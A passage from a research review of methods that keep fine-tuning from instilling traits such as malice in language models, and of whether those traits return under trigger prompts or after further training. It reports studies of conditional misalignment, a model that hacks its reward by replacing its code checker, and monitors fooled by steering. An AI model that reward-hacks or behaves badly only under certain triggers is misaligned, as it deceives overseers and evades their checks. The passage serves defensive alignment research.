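The backward shift remains after the vector is removed, but it predicts behaviour poorly. The two defended models are about equally malicious, although the steered model has moved away from the "evil" direction and the other has moved towards it. A monitor that measured only this direction could rate the steered model as safer than the original, which gave no malicious answers.

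The measurement used malicious text written in advance, so a monitor applied to the model's own answers might work better. Even so, a developer who has used a direction in training shouldn't rely on it afterwards to check whether the trait is gone, because the model's answers are better evidence.

### Traits that return in certain contexts

A model can score low for a trait on standard questions and still show it in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that a model can fit bad training examples either by shifting its behaviour everywhere or by learning to behave badly when some feature of those examples, such as a code template, is present. A remedy may undo the general shift but leave the bad behaviour that such features trigger.

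In the paper's simplest demonstration, the researchers trained GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the researchers moved the same questions to a maritime setting that had nothing to do with cooking, it gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time, depending on the question.

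Other experiments used insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond programming. The cues here were formats or stated purposes that resembled the training data:

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | At most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
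| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The last result is much weaker than the others, so a large amount of harmless training after the bad data removed most of the problem. The mixed data are more worrying, because real training sets usually combine many sources and a few bad examples can easily slip in.

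Inoculation prompting also left triggers. One training set contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples. After undefended training, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question was formatted like the 90 examples. Adding an inoculation prompt during training suppressed this in nine of ten runs when the test had no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%.

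The persona also returned under less obvious prompts: ones similar to the training prompt, ones with the opposite meaning, and some that shared only a few words with it. The results varied widely between runs. Under one of these prompts, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A second inoculation prompt did much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

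The source of the training answers also mattered. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the inoculation prompt made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, keeping the written reasoning in the training answers instead of stripping it lowered the same rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

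### How much of the protection is a change of context?

Riché and Warncke point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that training with a prompt and testing without one could by itself keep learned behaviour from appearing in the test, whatever the prompt means. The apparent protection would then be partly a failure of the training to carry over.

Riché and Warncke examined seven set-ups from earlier research on inoculation prompting. In some, training with a fixed, irrelevant prompt partly or completely suppressed a trait when the model was tested without that prompt. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings often brought back the wanted trait, as expected if the model had tied its learning to the exact wording, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted trait too. The effect was inconsistent, and in a set-up that taught Spanish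 and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better. Riché and Warncke could not say how much of the usual protection comes from the change of context.

At first sight, Grant and colleagues' controls seem to settle the matter for malice, since neutral instructions and random vectors gave almost no protection. But those tests used the same system prompt as the training. Changing only the system prompt, to the default that comes with Qwen, gave quite different results:

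| Training | Malice under the training system prompt | Malice under the default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.7 | About 85 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | 1.2 |

The defended models lost most of their remaining malice, while the undefended one lost about 7%. Models trained with instructions to be sycophantic, which don't ask for malice, lost 51.1 points on average. Models trained with a random vector lost 5.3 points, much like undefended ones. So the malice that survived preventative steering depended heavily on the system prompt, and a random vector did not produce the same dependence.

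Part of the drop could have less troubling explanations. An intermediate score may be easier to move than one near the top of the scale. The wording of Qwen's default prompt might also push the model away from malice directly, because it describes the model as a helpful assistant, and Grant and colleagues had used a very similar description for the non-malicious side of the "evil" vector.

A developer who tested the steered model only under the default prompt would see a score of 4.8 and might think the problem was almost solved, but the same weights scored 33.3 under the system prompt used in training. Grant and colleagues report the result for one alternative prompt, so their result doesn't show how often other contexts would lower the score, or whether any would raise it above 33.3.

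At least for prompts, some of the protection does not depend on context. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during the test. If the models had only learned to misbehave whenever they saw the prompt, restoring it should have removed the protection completely. The Hitler experiment had the opposite result, so how much of the protection depends on context evidently differs between prompts and datasets.

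### Predicting which prompts bring a trait back

A developer can't test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones to try. The model's internal state is a better guide than a prompt's wording.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests Qwen2.5 models trained on five kinds of harmful advice, with an inoculation prompt before every training example. On average, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

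For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the model began its answer. They measured its cosine similarity to the average state at the same point in the training examples. They did the same for models trained to write in capitals in a foreign language, with an inoculation prompt against the capitals. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that ordering the prompts by similarity also orders them perfectly by how strongly they bring the behaviour back:

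| Behaviour | Model size | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of meaning, from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations for capitals probably arise because a prompt that forbids capitals looks much like one that requires them. The model's internal state differs between the two prompts.

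This is only a correlation, but it could save a lot of testing. Computing the state takes one pass through the model for each prompt and question, without writing or judging an answer. A developer could screen thousands of prompts this way and run the full tests only on those closest to the training state.

The same screening should be possible after preventative steering, using the average training state with the vector still added as the point of comparison. If the result for prompts also holds for vectors, the riskiest contexts would be those that move the model towards that steered state without asking for the trait. The study did not include vectors, so the method would first need to be checked against actual behaviour.

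### Can a deleted vector act as a trigger?

Supporters of vectors and adapters have a good argument that triggers are less of a worry with these methods than with inoculation prompts. Anyone can type an inoculation prompt, or something like it, into the finished model. A vector or an adapter is part of the training software, so users can't supply it in a message once developers remove it. Riché and colleagues make this argument for inoculation adapters and consider it a principled reason to expect real removal of the trait.

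The reply rules out the exact training condition as a trigger, but text can still move activations in the vector's direction. The malicious prompts that Grant and colleagues used to build the "evil" vector shifted the average activation by the vector's full length, half of what a coefficient of 2 adds. Ordinary text may rarely shift activations further than that, but innocent text about cruelty or crime could still shift them part of the way.

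The training examples also share features unrelated to the vector, such as the system prompt, the conversation format and the subject matter. These remain available after deployment. The model may still learn part of the trait despite the vector, and it can associate that part with these shared features. The drop from 33.3 to 4.8 under another system prompt suggests that something like this happened.

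Testing for a trigger requires a comparison with the original model, because some prompts encourage a trait in any model. Riché and colleagues define the strength of a trigger as:

strength = (trait with the prompt − trait with a neutral prompt) in the trained model − (the same difference in the original model)

Suppose a prompt raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 30% in the trained model and from 0% to 5% in the original. The strength is 28 − 5 = 23 percentage points. If the rate rose by 28 points in both models, the strength would be zero, because the training would not have created the sensitivity.

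The one-number model from earlier sections predicts no triggers. Training with a vector of 2 left the weights with a trait level of 1. If some innocent text adds 0.3 to any model, the trained model goes from 1 to 1.3 and the original from 0 to 0.3. Both rise by the same amount, so the text's strength as a trigger is zero. For a trigger to exist, the weights must add different amounts in different contexts. Real networks can do this, so only tests on them can show whether training creates triggers.

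### Trigger tests on adapters

Riché and colleagues ran such tests on three of their nine set-ups: the two that taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in French and the one that taught Qwen3-32B to advertise products. They sampled 1,920 answers for each test condition and tried four kinds of system prompt that should not, on a literal reading, bring out the trait:

- prompts that negate the inoculation prompt
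- prompts with the same sentence structure but different content
- prompts that share keywords with it but have a harmless meaning
- prompts that place the model in the subject area of the training data

They compared these with irrelevant prompts and with no system prompt at all. The methods differed clearly:

| Method | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Many, including strong ones |
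| Plain inoculation adapter | None |
| Gated adapter | A few weak ones, in one set-up |
| Complementary-gated adapter | Clear ones in two set-ups, though weaker than with prompts |

The plain adapter produced slightly more capitals under the keyword prompts, but the original model did too, so the training did not cause the increase.

The complementary-gated adapter is the best test of whether deletion is enough to prevent triggers, because developers delete it and its gates just as they delete a plain adapter. This method still had triggers. The results probably differ because its gates respond to the input, so what the new adapter learns can vary with the context, and deleting the gates doesn't undo that uneven learning.

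By this reasoning, preventative steering should behave more like the plain adapter, because its vector is the same for every input and gives the model no varying signal to learn from. This is a reason for some optimism, but the explanation is untested.

Riché and colleagues also tried their prompts on models trained with preventative steering and with concept ablation. They tested two more set-ups, one with poetic style as the unwanted trait and one with misalignment from reckless financial advice. They describe the conclusions from all these additions as similar to the main ones. However, they don't rank preventative steering against the adapters in their discussion, and "similar" could mean either few triggers or many, so their description can't support a claim that vectors are as free of triggers as plain adapters.

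The extra tests add two cautions. When the trait was poetic style, prompts from the subject area slightly increased it after both inoculation prompting and the plain adapter, more than they did in the original model. These prompts may be a mild trigger, and this is the one sign of trouble for the plain adapter. Direct requests for an unwanted trait could also bring it out after training with any of the methods, and to a lesser extent after training on clean data. Riché and colleagues suspect that any fine-tuning weakens the refusal of harmful requests. Removing a vector or adapter therefore does not make a model resistant to direct requests for the trait.

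### An automated search for other triggers

Handwritten prompts can miss triggers that nobody thought of, so Riché and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model converses with another to try to expose bad behaviour. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the trait to look for and the subject of the training data. It was instructed not to ask for the trait or raise that subject directly.

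The researchers used the two set-ups based on reckless sports advice and audited four models in each: one with no defence, one with inoculation prompting, one with a plain adapter and one with a gated adapter. Each model went through 20 conversations of 10 turns. A judge picked the 50 most worrying prompts from each model's conversations, and the researchers then ran the models on the combined list, so a trigger found in one model could reveal the same weakness in another.

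On these prompts, the adapter models were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that triggers are absent or much rarer, which seems right. Each model answered each of the roughly 200 prompts only once, so a trigger that affected two or three prompts would barely change the average.

The auditor did not search for weaknesses in a model trained with preventative steering. Training with a vector could leave triggers that none of the four audited models share, and a list built from those models would probably miss them. Repeating the search on a model trained this way would fill the gap with fairly little work. The search should include the original training system prompt, since that is the one context already known to raise the malice score of a model trained with a vector.

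### Months of real use

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so conversation alone cannot train a trait back into it. But the range of situations changes over months of use, as customers write their own system prompts, conversations become long, and products connect the model to new tools and documents. Some of these situations may resemble the training data in ways the developers did not foresee.

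Rare behaviour that a small test misses can also appear in deployment. If a test of 200 independent answers contains no malicious ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (with 95% confidence). If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of that size would have only a 2% chance of finding even one case, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 daily.

The experiments on preventative steering described here all used research models, and none tracked a model after public release. Grant and colleagues state that their results do not establish that a model is safe to deploy. *Conditional misalignment* left out preventative steering partly because it is not common in commercial training, so there may be few deployed models to study.

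Inoculation prompting is closer to real use, since Anthropic trains Claude with it. But the company's 2025 study measured the benefit before deployment and without the training prompt, so it is better evidence that the benefit holds in ordinary tests than that it lasts through months of use. *Conditional misalignment* points out that the study trained the model on its own answers and written reasoning, both of which weakened triggers in the paper's experiments. It also suggests that reward hacking may be less strongly associated with general malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona is.

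The same Anthropic study also shows that realistic tests can mislead if they cover only chats. In a separate experiment, the researchers took a model that had learned to hack its rewards and gave it further safety training on chat-like prompts. Its misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent.

Monitoring a deployed model trained with preventative steering would therefore mean sampling its conversations by type of use, with extra samples from agent tasks and from settings close to the training data. Even then, a low rate of the unwanted behavior would be hard to attribute to the vector, because companies have little reason to release a version trained without it for comparison. They could privately run both versions on a sample of real requests, with users' consent, and compare the answers. They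 would have to repeat the comparison if they trained the deployed model further.

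## Whether the effect survives further training

Developers train many models further after release to add skills or fix faults, and customers fine-tune models on their own data. Customers usually don't know which vector the developers used, so they train without it. A low trait score before this training doesn't show how easily the model will pick up the trait during it.

That should depend on why the score is low. Three different states could produce the same score:

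- **Never learned:** the protected training left the model no more inclined towards the trait than before.
- **Suppressed:** the weights have learned the trait, but something else in the model holds it back.
- **Pushed below the starting level:** the model is further from the trait than it was before training.

Even if a model does not learn malice or flattery during fine-tuning, it has already encountered both in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions form early in this stage and still work on the finished model.

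### How fast the trait should return

In the one-number model, suppose later training uses data that require a trait level of 3, with no vector and a step size of 0.1. Each update then closes a tenth of the remaining distance:

| Vector in the earlier training | Trait level it left | Updates until the level reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0, same as the original model | 11 |
| 5 | −2 | 16 |

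A model below the starting level takes longest to reach a fixed level, although its first update is the largest (0.5, compared with 0.3 from a level of 0). The time taken is therefore a better measure than the initial speed.

Modeling suppression requires a second number, a gate *g* that can shut off what the model has learned, *a*. The trait level is then *g* × *a*, which is 0 both for a model that never learned the trait (*a* = 0, *g* = 1) and for one that suppresses it (*a* = 3, *g* = 0). With the same loss as before, the first update raises *a* to 0.3 in the model that never learned the trait, for a level of 0.3. In the suppressing model, it raises *g* to 0.9, for a level of 2.7, so opening the gate restores the trait much faster than the other model learns it.

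Experiments on removing knowledge have found a similar gap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures how many fine-tuning updates it takes to restore removed knowledge to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a trained model, it took 50 updates. It took 350 both for a model whose training data had never included the material and for one trained with a relative of gradient routing.

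Fast recovery is an imperfect sign of suppression, however. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning made networks stop using some rules of an artificial grammar. The networks relearned most of these rules faster than an untrained network learned them, but relearned the simplest ones more slowly because they first had to undo the suppression. After long enough fine-tuning, they lost their advantage on the other rules too.

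*UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained without it. When both were then trained on a few examples of the category, the unlearned models recovered less than the retrained ones on handwritten digits but more on faces. These were single runs, but they show why recovery times should be measured against a comparison model.

### Steering written into the weights

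*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tests whether steering written into a model's weights survives later training. The researchers took five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used steering to stop them refusing harmful requests and to shorten answers that were already brief.

Let *d* be the direction for the behaviour, with length 1, and *W* a table of weights that writes to the residual stream. The researchers removed refusal in two ways:

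full removal: *W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

partial removal: *W*′ = *W* − *a*(*dd*ᵀ*W*)

They fully removed the refusal direction from the three Llama models. For Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they chose a separate removal strength *a* for each layer, balancing the loss of refusal against changes to answers on harmless prompts. For the brevity direction, they changed the minus sign to a plus in all five models, which amplifies the weights' existing output along *d*.

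They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the answers and gave harmful ones low scores.

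The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

For brevity, they measured the average length of answers, in tokens, to 300 questions that asked for a very brief summary:

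| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The study summarises these results by the share of the steering effect that remains:

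preservation = (original − after training) ÷ (original − edited)

For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the fraction of the effect preserved after supervised fine-tuning is (96 − 51) ÷ (96 − 1) = 0.47. Averaged over the five models, supervised fine-tuning preserved 31% of the effect on refusal and 73% of the effect on brevity. RLHF preserved 98% of the effect on refusal and 103% of the effect on brevity, meaning that answers became even shorter.

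The researchers think steering fades when the training data work against it. OpenOrca contains refusals but little that rewards long-windedness. This explanation fits the averages, but the study did not vary the number of refusals, and SOLAR lost its brevity completely on the same data. The results also don't show that RLHF preserves steering better in general, because the RLHF training used different data, fewer than half as many updates and one-tenth the learning rate.

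Training the unedited models in the same way gives a better baseline. Supervised fine-tuning raised SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79% without any edit, so the edited model's 62% is not a full recovery. After RLHF, the unedited models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited ones, so the edit still kept answers shorter. The study has no such baseline for answer length after supervised fine-tuning, which may shorten answers by itself.

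### The edit stayed, but the behaviour came back

One might expect refusal to return because fine-tuning restores the weights that the edit removed. The researchers tested this by measuring how strongly the weights write along *d*:

recovery = (strength after training − strength after edit) ÷ (original strength − strength after edit)

Recovery averaged 0.4% over all 20 runs and never reached 2%. It averaged only 1% even where supervised fine-tuning had undone most of the effect on refusal. A second measure, which counts only changes that directly reverse the edit, never exceeded 0.8%.

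Fine-tuning changed the weights along *d* nearly three times as much as along a random direction, but it did not restore the original pattern. Suppose a layer originally writes along *d* with strength 10 for one input and 0 for another, or (10, 0). The edit changes this to (0, 0), and fine-tuning then changes it to (0, 0.2). The layer has recovered 2% of its original strength, but in response to a different input, so none of the original pattern has returned.

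At least 98% of the edit remained in the weights, but the model refused 61% of harmful requests on average. A developer who checked only the weights might wrongly conclude that the model still complied with such requests. The model must have recovered its refusals in some way other than reversing the edit. The study did not identify how, and it measured only the tables of weights that held the edit. Internal measurements were also a poor guide to behaviour after preventative steering.

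The study used models that had already learned to refuse and an edit that blocked refusal, so its results are mainly about suppressing a learned behaviour. Preventative steering instead changes what the model learns, and leaves no separate edit for further training to preserve or remove. The results therefore can't establish how long its protection lasts. They are still a reason for caution, because they show that ordinary fine-tuning can restore a behaviour even when only a tiny share of the examples show it.

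### The closest test so far

No published experiment appears to train a model with the vector and later train it without the vector. Grant and colleagues used the reverse order to reduce a trait that a model already had. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tests its models immediately after removing the vector.

The closest evidence concerns inoculation prompting. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of insecure code while telling it to be malicious. They then trained it on the same code without that instruction. For comparison, they suppressed misalignment in several ways in a model that the code had already made misaligned, then trained it on the code again. One of their methods, PEARL, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for recovering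 partway through a harmful answer.

The table shows the share of harmful answers to eight open-ended questions, averaged over three runs:

| Starting model | Before later training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4% | 9.3% | 16.2% |
| Misaligned, then safety fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Misaligned, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

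He and colleagues call the first model "base". This appears to mean the original model, because its starting rate of harmful answers was low, while the misaligned model gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time.

The inoculated model became misaligned about half as much as the original did, but the models that had learned the misalignment and then had it suppressed did at least as well as the inoculated one. This is the opposite of what the gate predicts. It probably happened because all the treated models, unlike the original, had already trained on this code and so had less to learn from seeing it again. PEARL's much better result also suggests that some kinds of suppression are hard to undo. Slow reacquisition alone therefore doesn't show that a model never learned a trait.

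He and colleagues also trained some of the suppressed models on 6,000 harmless solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Broad misalignment did not return, and in the model that had been safety fine-tuned it fell further, from 3.6% to 0.9%. However, the harmless data increased a behaviour closer to a shortcut, in which a model followed planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on hinted questions paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer had cut this behaviour to 5.9%, but it rose to 11.1% after training on the harmless data. These tests did not include the inoculated model.

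### An experiment that would decide it

Grant and colleagues' set-up would suit a direct test. After training with the vector on their milder malicious data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 1.3 for malice, close to the original model's 0.0. The later training would need five starting models:

1. the original model
2. a model trained on harmless answers to the same questions, which has seen the format but not the malice
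3. a model trained on the malicious answers with the vector
4. a model trained on the harmless answers with the vector, to show what the vector does by itself
5. a model trained on the malicious answers without the vector, then on harmless ones until its score falls to about 1.3

Researchers would then train a copy of each model on harsher malicious conversations that none of them had seen, without the vector, and count the updates until the malice score reached 50. They would train another copy of each on harmless data. The second model is the main comparison:

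| State of the defended model | Later training on malicious data | Later training on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the trait | Reaches 50 about as fast as the second model | Trait stays at the original level |
| Suppresses the trait | Reaches 50 sooner, much like the fifth model | Trait may rise above the original level |
| Pushed below the starting level | Reaches 50 later, and later still after a stronger vector | Trait returns to the original level and stops there |

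Testing the prediction about how harmless data affects a model that scores below its starting level requires a trait other than malice, because a malice score can't fall below zero. Optimism would work, since training with the vector left the model's optimism score about ten points below the original model's.

The defended model may not fit into one row. Its activations could start well below the original level along the "evil" direction while other parts of the network have learned some malice. If later training removed the backward shift, that might be enough to expose the malice, in which case the model would behave as if it had suppressed the trait.

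Some details of the design could change the answer:

- **Frequent tests.** In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one model that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour showed it in 2–3% of answers after ten retraining examples and in 88% after twenty-five. Widely spaced tests would miss such a jump.
- **The same adapter set-up.** That model held out for the first ten examples only when the researchers had merged its adapter into the main weights. Every model should therefore start the later training with its earlier adapter merged and a new one attached.
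- **Harmless data in a similar form.** *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text brought back forgotten content more readily when its sentence structure matched the forgotten material than when only its topic did.
- **Checks on other abilities.** In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one model quickly recovered what it had forgotten but failed completely on the material it was supposed to keep. A fast return of malice would mean little if the answers had become incoherent.
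- **More than one system prompt.** Traits can return in particular contexts, so the tests should include the prompt from the original training.

Training five starting models on two kinds of later data, with five repeats of each combination, would take 50 runs. At about 15 minutes each, the runs would take roughly 13 hours, plus time for the initial training and the judging.

Reward hacking would need a separate version of the test, because the model must first discover the hack. Researchers could use the environment where Qwen3-4B learned to replace the function that checked its code. They would train a model there with a hacking vector, remove the vector, and count how many further updates pass before hacking becomes dominant. They could compare that count with the 80 to 100 updates that undefended models needed to find the loophole.
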